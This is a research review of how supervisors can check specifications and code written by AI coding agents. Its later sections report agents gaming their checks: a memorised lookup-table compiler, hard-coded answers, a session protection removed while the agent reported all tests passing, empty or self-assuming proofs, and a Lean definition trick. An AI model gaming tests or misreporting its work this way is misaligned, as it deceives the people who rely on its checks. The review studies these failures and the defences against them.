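Agents can also write property-based tests, but they often have to get the intent from documentation. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote Hypothesis tests, and examined each failure before deciding whether to report a bug.

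The agent produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them, drawn at random from the 80% that an AI model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Because the sample is small, the true share of valid reports could plausibly lie between 42% and 70%. The two reviewers also often disagreed before discussing their verdicts. Under a stricter scoring scheme, 18 of the 21 top-rated reports were valid.

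Maaz and colleagues sent five reports to the packages' maintainers, who accepted fixes for three. One of these corrected a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, that sometimes returned negative numbers when it never should. A fourth fix was still awaiting a decision when the paper came out. The fifth report was about a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent had tested that Easter always falls on a Sunday, but the function can also return dates in the older Julian calendar, and some of these are not Sundays when read as modern dates. The maintainers said this was intended, though they agreed it was confusing.

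In another case, the agent assumed that the `LookupDict` class should behave like an ordinary Python dictionary, but its maintainer had explained in 2022 that it wasn't meant to. Both properties were reasonable guesses from the code, and only someone who knew the intended behavior could reject them.

Software that an agent has just built may have no long-established documentation, but there is usually a request. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to start from that request, using 25 applications that coding agents had built from requirements documents. One testing agent wrote properties from the requirements document before it was allowed to open the code, while the other saw only the code. Both used Claude Opus 5.

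| | Started from the requirements | Saw only the code |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this agent alone | 56 | 43 |

Another AI model decided which failures were real bugs. The researchers checked 25 of its verdicts by hand and agreed that all 25 bugs were valid. Bugs found only from the requirements were more often broken workflows, while those found only from the code were more often crashes on malformed input. An agent that drew its properties only from the requirements found fewer bugs than one that used only the code, so the requirements should be a starting point rather than the only source of properties.

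A chat application shows why the source of a property matters even when both agents find the same bug. The requirements let a member with the right permission remove anyone of equal or lower rank. The code that performs the removal followed this rule, but the code that decides whether to show the "remove" button did not.

The agent that saw only the code tested whether the two parts agreed, found that they did not, and suggested changing the correct one. That change would have made the test pass, but both parts would then have violated the requirements. The agent that started from the requirements suggested the right fix. It also kept its properties in a plain-language list, so a supervisor could compare them with the original request without reading the tests.

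### A restricted language for people who cannot program

A different approach is to have the user approve a formal statement that reads almost like English. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, built a system called Astrogator for Ansible, a language that administrators use to set up computers remotely. It is meant to work as follows:

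1. The user describes a task in plain language.
2. The system expresses the task in a restricted query language, whose concepts match those that the user would use but have exact meanings.
3. The user confirms that the query says what they want and resolves any ambiguity.
4. A language model writes an Ansible program.
5. A verifier works out what the program would do in general, without running it on a real computer, and compares this with the query.

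The user never has to read the Ansible code, where mistakes can be hard to see. In one task, the program had to set a variable called `key` in a system file. Some generated programs replaced any line starting with `key` instead of `key=`, so they could also have overwritten a variable called `keys`. In another task, programs tried to install a Python package under a name that works on one version of Linux but not another. A user would need to know both Ansible and the operating system to notice these mistakes.

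On 21 tasks, the verifier confirmed 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures measure how well the verifier compares programs with queries, not how well users can tell whether a query is right. A query can also leave out something the user cares about. Councilman and colleagues give the example of a request to create a file at a certain location, which does not specify the file's contents or owner. A program could match the query and still get these wrong.

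The restricted language works because Ansible programs mostly use a limited set of familiar operations, such as installing a package or starting a service. Each new field would need its own query language and a verifier that encodes what the operations do. Councilman and colleagues do not expect their verification method to work for every programming language.

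## What practitioners report about working with each formalism

How much an agent can relieve a supervisor depends on which parts of the work are hard. Experiments on short tasks show little about this because they leave out months of maintenance, review by colleagues and unverified libraries. Four interview studies cover these matters: one on property-based tests, one on refinement types and two on deductive verification.

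### Who took part

Nearly all the participants were skilled, and most had chosen the tool they talked about. Goldstein and colleagues held 30 interviews at Jane Street, a financial firm that relies heavily on property-based tests. Participants who stated their experience had used these tests for a median of six years. The researchers also looked for people who disliked the method but found only two. Both talked mainly about cases where it had helped.

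Mugnier and colleagues interviewed 14 Dafny users who had each worked on a project of more than 500 lines. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who prove programs correct and analysed 29 of the interviews. Seventeen of the 30 help develop tools they use. Only Gamboa and colleagues recruited beginners, who already knew Haskell.

These studies therefore show what stays hard after years of practice better than they show what deters beginners. None includes non-programmers who supervise software, and none measures how often participants judged a specification correctly. A count such as "16 of 30" means only that 16 people raised a point in conversation, and others might have agreed if asked.

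### Property-based tests at Jane Street

Developers at Jane Street usually noticed an obvious property first and then wrote a property-based test for it, although researchers often assume that developers decide to write the test and then look for a property. In 17 of the 30 interviews, developers described comparing a program with a trusted one. In 11 they described round trips, where converting a value and then converting it back should return the original, and in 11 they described textbook properties, such as that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. Seven described tests that only try to make the program crash.

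One participant said the method works best for "a really good abstraction with a complicated implementation". The shared-elements function would fit that description if the lists were long enough to need a clever program, because its definition would stay just as short.

Twelve participants used properties as documentation, and 18 talked about their value in code review. A comment can go out of date unnoticed, whereas the testing tool rechecks a property whenever the tests run. One developer said "I really dread seeing 10,000 lines of tests" and found that a short property gave much more confidence in the code. The same developer also remembered a bug in published code that property-based tests had missed because the generator never produced the relevant case. Reviewers can read a short property quickly, but they also have to know which inputs the tool tried.

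Other participants found examples easier to read than properties. Most tests at Jane Street record what the program prints, and the developer decides whether that output is right. One participant could make a "snap judgment" about this output but sometimes found it very difficult to turn that judgment into a property. Answering TiCoder's questions about outputs takes the same ability, so it is encouraging that experienced programmers report having it too.

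Finding properties slowed down 16 of the 30 participants. One worked on a server whose behaviour was too nuanced to capture in any neat logical rule. Others struggled with programs that keep hidden data between calls or interact with large outside systems. This is a problem for supervisors because the web applications that people ask agents to build usually do both.

Generators caused more complaints. In 17 interviews, participants needed inputs that met a precondition, such as valid postal addresses, which random text almost never satisfies. Participants wrote generators by hand in 19 interviews and let a tool derive them from the program's types in 19, with some overlap. Several called the handwritten ones tedious or a lot of effort. Developers also had trouble choosing how often each kind of input should appear. One described their chosen probabilities as random guesses, and another saw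 a conflict between covering every case and resembling real data.

Eleven participants admitted they did not think hard enough about whether a passing test had tested much. Three of them had stopped improving their properties after catching a couple of bugs, and the rest trusted the generators. Others did check. Eight looked at some generated inputs, seven planted bugs to see whether the tests would find them, and two measured how much of the code the tests ran. One had built a small tool that draws the inputs one at a time.

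Looking at inputs is the check a non-expert could most easily copy. Someone who cannot read the generator for the shared-elements test can still look through 20 pairs of lists and notice that no value repeats. But the tool has to display the inputs, and the version of QuickCheck used at Jane Street hides its output when a test passes.

Developers often ran these tests after every edit and allowed them between 50 milliseconds and 30 seconds. An agent can work while its supervisor does something else, so it could run the tests for much longer and catch rarer bugs.

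### Nineteen LiquidHaskell users

Gamboa and colleagues watched 12 newcomers to LiquidHaskell follow a short tutorial and then build a queue out of two lists. The newcomers had to write a refinement type, correct a faulty one, write code to fit a given type, explain what a type meant and define helper functions. Seven were professional developers, four were undergraduates and one was a faculty member with a doctorate in theorem proving. The study also included seven experienced users, six of whom no longer used LiquidHaskell. They either talked through a project of their own or worked on it while the researchers watched.

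Gamboa and colleagues grouped the difficulties into nine barriers:

| Barrier | New users (of 12) | Experienced users (of 7) | Affects mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear divide between Haskell and LiquidHaskell | 11 | 5 | reading and passing |
| Confusing verification features | 11 | 4 | reading and passing |
| Unfamiliarity with proof engineering | 7 | 5 | choosing conditions and passing |
| Limits of automatic proof | – | 7 | passing |
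| Slow checks and solver limits | – | 6 | passing |
| Unhelpful error messages | at least 6 | 7 | passing |
| Limited support in the editor | at least 5 | at least 2 | reading and passing |
| Too few learning resources | – | 4 | reading and passing |
| Difficult installation | – | 3 | setting up |

A dash means that the barrier came up only among the experienced users, who had worked on larger projects outside a prepared tutorial. The study was not designed to measure how common or serious each barrier is, so the counts are a poor basis for ranking them. The last column is this report's interpretation, since the researchers did not sort the barriers by whether they affect reading a specification or getting code to pass.

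Some of the reading problems came from notation. In one exercise, `xs` meant a whole list structure in the refinement type but only the plain list inside it in the code. One newcomer stared at this for three minutes before asking for help. An agent could avoid the problem by using names consistently across the type and the code, and a supervisor could reasonably insist on it.

In another exercise, the code was hard to judge without the type. A function that combined two lists stopped when the first was empty and used only the first element of the second. One participant thought this was a bug because it seemed to discard the rest of the second list. But the type required the second list to be exactly one element longer than the first, so when the first was empty, the second had only one element. Someone who reviewed the code without reading the type might have asked the agent to fix a correct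 program.

Newcomers also wrote types that were too weak. For a function that removes one element from a queue, one participant required only that the queue get shorter. A function that emptied a queue of five would satisfy this. The intended answer requires the queue to be exactly one element shorter, but even that doesn't determine which element the function removes. At least three participants wrote postconditions that were too weak and noticed only when they saw the solution. They missed the problem in conditions they had just written themselves, so a supervisor reading an agent's draft may well miss it too.

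The study probably understates how hard it is to find the right conditions. The researchers had planned an exercise in which participants worked out a complex invariant themselves. They dropped it after pilot participants spent over 30 minutes on it, and gave later participants most of the invariants.

For experienced users, the hardest part was getting their code to pass. One added a single property to a finished program and found errors throughout it. Another recalled that checking a whole project took about five hours. A third had to split a function that deletes from a tree into a chain of smaller ones, one for each case in the proof, which made the code harder to read. Error messages often didn't help. One participant described a message like "5 is not less than 4", which is true but doesn't show where the 5 came from.

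After one experienced user defined a helper function, every property passed because the helper had introduced a contradictory assumption. The user was suspicious enough to investigate, but someone who sees only that all of an agent's checks passed has less reason to be suspicious.

Domínguez and Spiwack are more positive about everyday use. They added refinement types to a function that replaces variables in a formula and did not have to change the function, whereas 12 of the 19 participants in the interview study said they had to write their Haskell differently. But when Domínguez and Spiwack deliberately put a bug into the function, LiquidHaskell reported no errors, because the types did not express the rule that the bug broke. They had to enforce that rule by restricting which operations the rest of the program could use.

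Alcides Fonseca, who worked on the study with Gamboa and colleagues, recommends using liquid types mostly for light, fully automatic checks and switching to a proof assistant such as Lean when a proof needs manual steps. That would remove some of the worst barriers to passing verification. But Fonseca also thinks newcomers cannot easily acquire the expertise to recognise which properties are worth checking, and easier proofs do not help with that. Similarly, in an earlier study of liquid types for Java, which Gamboa and colleagues summarise, all 30 participants were interested in adopting them but found complex specifications difficult to understand without documentation.

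### Where Dafny specifications come from

The Dafny users in Mugnier and colleagues' study pieced their specifications together from documentation, design documents, tests and existing code. Documentation is often vague. Tests cover only single inputs, which one participant described generalising into theorems. Code contains every detail, including ones that don't matter, and one participant found extracting properties from a Java program extremely time-consuming.

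Two participants who worked on cryptography first wrote their requirements in plain English, using words such as MUST and MAY and avoiding anything that looked like code. For example, one requirement was that if the input contains an unencrypted data key, the function must attempt to encrypt it. A tool then copied each sentence into the program as a comment, and a developer wrote the matching Dafny contract next to it, so the designer could see which contract covered which requirement. Keeping the sentences, contracts and code consistent took a lot of work.

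A list that pairs each requirement, written as a plain sentence, with a Dafny contract is close to what a supervisor of an agent would want, since someone who cannot read Dafny could still check whether a requirement is missing. But they could not check whether a contract matches its sentence, and if an agent wrote both, either might be more accurate than the other.

Another participant warned that a specification that closely resembles the code is about as likely to contain a mistake as the code itself, and wrote a second, more abstract layer that hid the algorithm. A colleague in the study compressed the main guarantees of a system into half a page. That is short enough for a supervisor to read carefully, although it relies on the definitions it uses.

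### Errors that testing and review caught

Participants who had built substantial verified software all tested it too. One team, after extensive testing with generated inputs, ran its verified program alongside the existing one on real requests for months and found seven or eight differences between the two. In another project, a small verified routine failed an ordinary test because Dafny had translated it incorrectly into the language in which it ran. In a third, someone had changed unverified code without updating the contract that Dafny assumed for it, so the proofs relied on a false statement.

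Six of the 14 participants could not compare a new program with an old one because they were building something new to a new specification, as people who use coding agents often do. They could still test assumed contracts and translated code, but they had no existing system to get the right answers from.

One participant considered code review the only opportunity to check whether a contract is strong enough. This participant's rule of thumb was to make the postcondition as tight as possible, then the precondition as permissive as possible. If a precondition is not needed to prove the postcondition, the postcondition is probably too weak.

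The discount contract from the same study, for example, limits the percentage to 100 but promises only that the result is not negative. That promise would also hold at 150%, so someone probably had a stronger one in mind. A tool could search for such cases by deleting one precondition at a time and rerunning the proof, and its findings would be easy to explain to a non-expert. The tool would miss the shared-elements contract that permits an empty list, because that contract has no preconditions to delete.

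### Who reads the specification and who reads the code

Ten of the 14 Dafny users reviewed code with colleagues. They generally did not review proofs, since the verifier had already checked them. In one project, reviewers paid the most attention to the specification, then the Dafny program, then the translated code. One participant reviewed only the contracts of outside libraries, which Dafny assumes are correct without checking them.

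People with a background in formal methods tended to focus on the specification, while those from software engineering focused on the code that would run. Production and security teams often read only the translated Java, which one participant called "more democratic" because more people could take part. But one participant complained of having three times as much to check as in a normal change, because the specification, the program and its translation could all change together.

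A programmer who supervises an agent will probably be tempted to do the same and read the familiar Java. This may catch translation errors, but it brings back the work the specification was meant to save. If they have time to read only one, the contract is the better choice, because tests can compare the translation with the original but cannot determine what the code is meant to do.

Brugger and colleagues found that reading specifications is not necessarily easier than reading code. One participant, asked about checking that a specification is right, said that "specifications are harder to understand than the code". This is consistent with the Dafny user's half page, because a half-page theorem about a whole system can take longer to understand than several pages of loops.

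Participants in 15 of the 29 interviews found it hard to communicate with people who are not verification experts. One said they had to choose between asking for trust and laying out all the issues. A common solution was to use concrete examples and counterexamples, which the experiments on database queries and candidate programs also tried. Experts seem to need counterexamples too, since ten participants wanted them for their own debugging.

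### Where verification practitioners struggle

Participants in Brugger and colleagues' study disagreed about whether specifying or proving is harder. Twelve of 29 named the proof as one of the most challenging parts. Others had trouble with specifications: seven with expressing requirements formally, five with deciding how strong a specification should be, and four with the amount they had to write. One called transcribing the user's intent the bottleneck. The researchers were surprised that specification was sometimes the main obstacle, since the difficulty of proofs is much better known.

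One participant described looking for a specification strong enough to be worth proving but weak enough to prove. Another simplified difficult problems by "reducing our expectations", which meant removing requirements. A person who does this knows which requirements are gone, but an agent can also remove requirements to finish a proof, and its supervisor may then see only that the proof succeeded.

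Eleven participants considered verification infeasible or of little use unless requirements are well defined. Twelve mentioned having to maintain proofs as software changes, and some preferred to verify code that rarely changes. Both conditions are hard to meet with coding agents because people often work out what they want while the agent is building, as Agarwal and colleagues found.

### Contracts, Alloy and TLA+

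There is less evidence about contracts outside Dafny. Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira (2025), in *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?*, combined 1,420 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow with a survey of 31 practitioners. The questions were mostly about Dafny (530), Frama-C (474) and Eiffel (289), so the results mix contracts checked while the program runs with contracts checked by a prover. The main obstacles were steep learning curves and poor usability, much as in the interviews. Before collecting the questions, Oliveira and colleagues screened 600 papers for practical challenges with such languages and found only nine relevant ones.

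Forum questions also provide little information about contracts that are too weak, the mistake that matters most for supervision, because developers have nothing to ask about when a check succeeds.

None of these studies examines Alloy or TLA+ in depth. Oliveira and colleagues excluded papers about Alloy from their search, and Brugger and colleagues left out model checking as a different technique, though they note that researchers who study it also identify slow tools as a problem. The experiments on temporal logic show how people misread single formulas, but not what it is like to keep a model consistent with a program for a year, which is probably the greater difficulty when an agent changes the program every day.

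### What an agent can take over

The human costs in these studies fall into three kinds of work:

| Work | What practitioners found hard | If an agent writes the code and proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | finding properties, expressing intent in formal notation | the agent can draft it, but the person still has to decide what they want |
| Getting the check to pass | invariants, hints, error messages, slow solvers, repairs after changes | most of the effort moves to the agent, but delays and computing costs remain |
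| Validating the specification | weak postconditions, unseen generator inputs, trusted assumptions | this stays with the supervisor |

This division is an inference, because the participants mostly described proofs and tests that people had written. Mugnier and colleagues finished their interviews in March 2025, and eight participants in Brugger and colleagues' study spoke of AI as something to look forward to.

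The case for handing proofs over to agents is strong. Dafny users described adding 50 assertions at one point in a program and spending a month reorganising proofs that had become unreliable. One called it "soul crushing" to redo proofs that had seemed finished. Repeating this work does not demoralise an agent, and recent models restored the missing contracts and proofs for nearly all 110 Dafny programs in the test described earlier. But some of the interviewees' projects had more than 10,000 lines, so success on small programs may not carry over to projects of that size.

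The supervisor may still have to do some of the proof work. Even participants with years of experience had trouble telling whether a failed proof meant faulty code or a missing hint. If an agent gives up after many attempts, someone has to decide whether to change the code, simplify the requirement or pay for more attempts. A non-expert could reasonably ask the agent for an input on which the program fails. Finding one would make the decision much easier, but failing to find one would leave open whether the code is faulty.

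Generators fall between the second and third kinds of work. An agent can write one in seconds, which removes the tedium that people at Jane Street complained about. But their doubts about what a generator produces would probably grow if the supervisor hadn't written it. The same applies to helper functions in refinement types and to assumed contracts in Dafny.

A supervisor who only approves an agent's draft specification also misses the chance to discover what they want by writing it. One Jane Street developer said that properties force people to think clearly about their code, and some Dafny users wrote specifications first to understand the design. Backx, Juhošová and colleagues (2026), in *Programs and Proofs in Practice*, likewise found that users of Agda, Rocq and Lean use types to plan their programs. Writing the requirements in plain language first, as the two cryptography developers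 did, would keep some of this benefit without requiring the supervisor to learn Dafny.

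## Tests of whether coding agents exploit their specifications

The practitioners in these interviews wanted their checks to find mistakes. A coding agent often works until its checks pass, and many models learn to code through training that rewards passing checks. Researchers have measured how often agents pass the checks without doing what the user wanted. Most of these experiments use example tests, and a few use formal contracts.

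### Single features and combined features

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench from 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the JSON data format to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a written description, starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run repeatedly. Each visible test covers a single feature. The held-out tests, an average of 93 per task, combine these features. For a database, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a held-out test may do both in one query and filter the groups. The description requires such combinations, and the reference solutions pass both sets of tests.

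Nearly all the agents ended close to a full score on the visible tests, so a supervisor who saw only those scores could hardly have told the good programs from the bad ones. The gap between the visible and held-out pass rates grew with the size of the task, by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code according to the paper's abstract. In the main text, the figure is about 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. On that trend, the 90th percentile would be about 50 points higher for the kernel than for the JSON parser. On tasks above 25,000 lines, the worst gap was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to any single project.

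Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code. They tested several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, in the open-source agent OpenCode. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had gaps. In a comparison of ways to organise the agent's work, Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. Models released since then, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, may have smaller gaps on the same tasks, but people will probably also give them larger tasks.

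### A memorised compiler and an honest database

The most blatant case involved a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

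Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run kept the lookup table because it passed more of the visible tests. A supervisor who asks for several versions and picks the one that passes the most tests could make the same mistake, even if only one version cheats.

Such exploits were rare. Most large gaps came from programs whose features did not work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. It handled joining, grouping and filtering in separate pieces of code that did not share information about the tables, so it could not group rows by a column that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate, but it still counts toward the gap, so the average gap does not measure how often agents cheat.

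A compiler that does not work at all fails both sets of tests, so its gap is zero. The held-out score therefore matters as much as the gap.

### More tests, more work and more supervision

Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by showing the agent tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that the extra tests help when the agent can build the combination but had no reason to, and can widen the gap when the combination is hard to get right.

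Letting the agents work longer did not reliably close the gap either, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. An earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, found the same with programs for graphics chips. The agents could see how fast each program ran on its own, but not whether it sped up the training of a whole AI model. The gap between visible and real success grew from 26 percentage points at the tenth step to 58 at the hundredth.

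That earlier study also had agents review their own progress at intervals for signs that they were exploiting the benchmark. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. Without reviews, 78.5% of the graphics programs improved on the visible measure but not on the real one. Two review schedules cut this to about 60%, and two others made no improvement. On a second set of problems, one schedule raised the rate from 44% to 65%. Self-review is easy to add, but these results give little reason to rely on it.

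Human supervision did not remove the gap between visible and held-out test results. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The developers had used a well-known suite of over 900 test programs, all of them valid, so nothing had checked that the compiler rejected invalid ones.

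The resulting 14.5-point gap probably understates the problem, because half of the held-out tests (150 of 299) came from the suite the compiler's developers had already used. If the compiler passed all 150 of those, it passed only about 66% of the rest, which would make the gap about 31 points.

### Held-out tests and AI judges

A supervisor could also have another AI model read the finished program and look for cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared this method with held-out tests on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent could read and edit the file that contained the visible tests, so cheating was easy. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

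On nine of the problems, the tests themselves were faulty, for instance because they accepted only one of several right answers. The results on these differ sharply from those on the other 145:

| | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 sound problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Partial shortcuts, 145 sound problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
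| Hard-coded answers, 9 faulty problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A partial shortcut is a program that solves some inputs and guesses the rest, for example by always answering 0 for large inputs. Gabor and colleagues do not count these as clear cheating, since a partial solution may be the agent's best effort. But a supervisor who believes the problem is solved is as wrong as they would be if the agent had clearly cheated.

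Across all the problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Ten of these hard-coded answers or took shortcuts, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts, all by Claude Code, passed every test, visible and held-out. Randomly chosen held-out tests come from the same collection as the visible ones, so a guess that passes one set tends to pass the other. SpecBench's held-out tests are more demanding because they combine features in ways that the visible tests do not.

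The AI judges did better. On the sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests add little to a judge. The evidence for this is thin, because their data contained only 12 cases of cheating, and the rates they report imply that only about four of those were on sound problems. People reviewed the programs that some method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so the figures could omit cheating that no method flagged. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on large projects, where other researchers have had less success with them.

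Further tests of newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, used a simpler, uniform setup and showed no clear overall trend in cheating over time. Cheating declined among Anthropic's reasoning models, but the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so the cheating may have moved to harder tasks.

### When the tests contradict the request

The faulty problems suggest a cause of exploitation that a supervisor can address, which is conflict between the description and the tests. Suppose the description of the shared-elements function forbids repeats, but one test expects [2,2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]. No program can satisfy both, so an agent has to report the conflict, fail the test, or break the rule against repeats to pass it.

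When a test contradicts the task description, agents seldom report the conflict. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 81% of the time when given such tests on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from Python projects. In one example, the description asked for code that gives a visitor a new session identifier, which protects against a known attack, but an altered test contradicted this. The agent removed the protection and reported that all tests passed.

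SpecGuard looks for conflicts between a task's description and its tests before the agent starts. One AI model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. A second model translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean's proof checker then tries to establish that no program can satisfy both. The proof covers only the translations, so it doesn't show a conflict in the original task if one of them is wrong. People inspected 60 of the proofs and judged 52 faithful to the original task.

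The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave these results as part of SpecGuard and as a judge that simply read the task:

| | SpecGuard | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found | 57% | 60% |
| Wrongly reported no conflict | 8% | 40% |
| Inconclusive | 35% | 0% |
| False alarm on an unaltered task | 6% | 2% |

SpecGuard's main advantages over the judge were that it reported uncertainty where the judge gave a wrong answer and that it backed most of its findings with a proof (51% of all altered tasks). These mattered more than any difference in the number of conflicts found. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts. It found nine of 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects.

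### Changing what earns a reward

Developers who train coding models face the same problem on a larger scale, because training makes any behaviour that earns a reward more common. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviews four kinds of reward for the Qwen models. It argues that a check should need few resources, closely match what the user wants and be hard to exploit, and that the usual methods each lack one of these qualities. Tests need few resources and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what the user wants. AI judges cover more, but a stronger model can learn to fool them. Expert review is too slow for training.

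In training records for an internal Qwen model, the model solved 60% of its tasks overall, 47% when it tampered with the tests' expected results, and 72% when it retrieved an existing solution. These are correlations, and a model may tamper mostly when it is already stuck. Still, they suggest that locking the test files is not enough if the agent can look up the answer elsewhere.

The team then added two safeguards. An AI judge filtered out training tasks with unclear instructions or tests that did not match them, and a monitor checked the agent's actions for shortcuts. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all tasks, the total share that passed the tests fell from about 69% to 61%, so someone who looked only at passing tests would have thought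 the model had got worse. The figures do not separate the filter's effect from the monitor's. The team does not expect any fixed reward to keep working as models improve.

### Full marks from the Dafny verifier

Automated programming systems exploited weak specifications before language models existed. Gabor and colleagues recount that GenProg, a system that evolves programs by trial and selection, had to sort a list and returned an empty one. This passed because the check tested only whether the output was in order.

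Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, saw something similar with formal contracts. Tan trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Dafny programs for given contracts. A program earned the full reward if Dafny verified it and a smaller one if it only compiled. On problems outside the training set, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum.

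Tan then read the model's answers to five of these problems in the training logs. One contract required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0 for every input. This satisfied the contract, so Dafny correctly accepted it. The logged answers became shorter and more alike as training went on.

In another problem, the contract included a function that already calculated the answer, and the model called it. Tan counts this as gaming too, because the model did not have to work out the algorithm. That spoils a training exercise, but it would usually be fine for a supervisor, since the program returns the right result.

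Nobody knows how much of the 58.1% came from such contracts, and five problems are too few for an estimate. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of Dafny tasks on difficulty, how well each contract matched its description, and how much of the solution it gave away. Only 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks passed the filter based on these ratings. In the collection used in the first run, 196 of 677 passed.

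In training on the filtered tasks, average reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The lower reward on this set does not measure gaming either, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the set drew on other sources. In a later run, the model could revise its program after reading Dafny's error messages, and it ended with 31.1% of the programs verified. But that model had 30 billion parameters, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the error messages alone.

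### Safeguards in later training

When a model also writes the contract, the easiest way to succeed is to write one that demands nothing of the code. Huang and colleagues had this problem when they trained models to write Dafny contracts for existing code. Their reward gives up to 0.50 for a contract that compiles and verifies, and up to 0.50 more for one that rejects wrong outputs. With these rules alone, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, while a meaningful contract whose proof failed would earn 0.20. They therefore give no reward if the model writes an empty contract, uses `assume` or changes the code.

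They did not measure the effect of these bans, but they did train a small model without parts of the reward. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the model's contracts rejected 19.1% of them instead of 22.2%. Without the reward for verification, the contracts rejected 29.4% of wrong outputs, but fewer contracts verified than before training, because the model had learned to write strict ones that Dafny could not prove. Training with either reward alone pushed the model towards contracts that a supervisor could not use.

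One example shows why a trusted specification is not a safe target. A function reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference contract required only that the item exist if the function answers "yes", so a function that always answers "no" would pass. A model rewarded for matching or exceeding the reference added the missing requirement for only the first item in the list, after which it could earn no more reward. A model rewarded for rejecting wrong outputs covered every item.

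Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, fix the specification and let the model write the code and the proof. An audit compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for assumptions that replace proofs. Its verdict outranks the verifier's:

| What the model submits | Score before small deductions |
|---|---|
| A complete proof with the specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
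| An honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| A program that verifies only because the specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

An honest partial proof always scores higher than a trick that the audit can detect. After training, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters verified 93.5% of unseen DafnyBench programs, up from 66.1%, counting only programs that passed the audit. The main experiments do not compare training with and without the audit, so they show that a model can improve under these rules but not how much cheating the rules prevented.

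### What the grader caught in Vero

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Lean, provides better evidence of what agents try. It tested GPT-5.5 at two levels of effort, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 on writing and proving 43 whole projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best, GPT-5.5 at high effort, completed 27 of the projects when it had to write both the code and the proofs.

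The grader creates a fresh project and copies in only the parts that the agent may edit, which discards any changes to the specifications. It then rejects any proof that relies on an unapproved assumption. Finally, it looks for definitions that would make proofs trivial, such as one that makes "less than or equal" true for every pair of values.

The check for assumptions rejected 368 results, about 1.7% of the total across all agents and both versions of the task. Most of these used a standard Lean command that settles a claim by running compiled code, which Lean's small, trusted proof checker does not examine. Few seem to have been attempts to deceive, and in the example that Ye and colleagues give, the claim was true. They also report that cheating accounted for 14% of the specifications that the best agent failed to complete, and the label appears to include this shortcut.

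A more serious case came up during the benchmark's development, in a submission for a task to find shortest paths in a network. The agent defined the function used in the proof as whatever the right answer is, which no computer can run, and then told Lean to run ordinary code in its place. The proof was true by definition and established nothing about the code that ran.

That code happened to work. It agreed with the reference program on 20,440 generated networks, so neither held-out tests nor a stronger specification would have exposed the trick. The grader now rejects the language feature that made the trick possible. The danger for a supervisor would come later, if an agent broke the code while editing it and the proof still succeeded.

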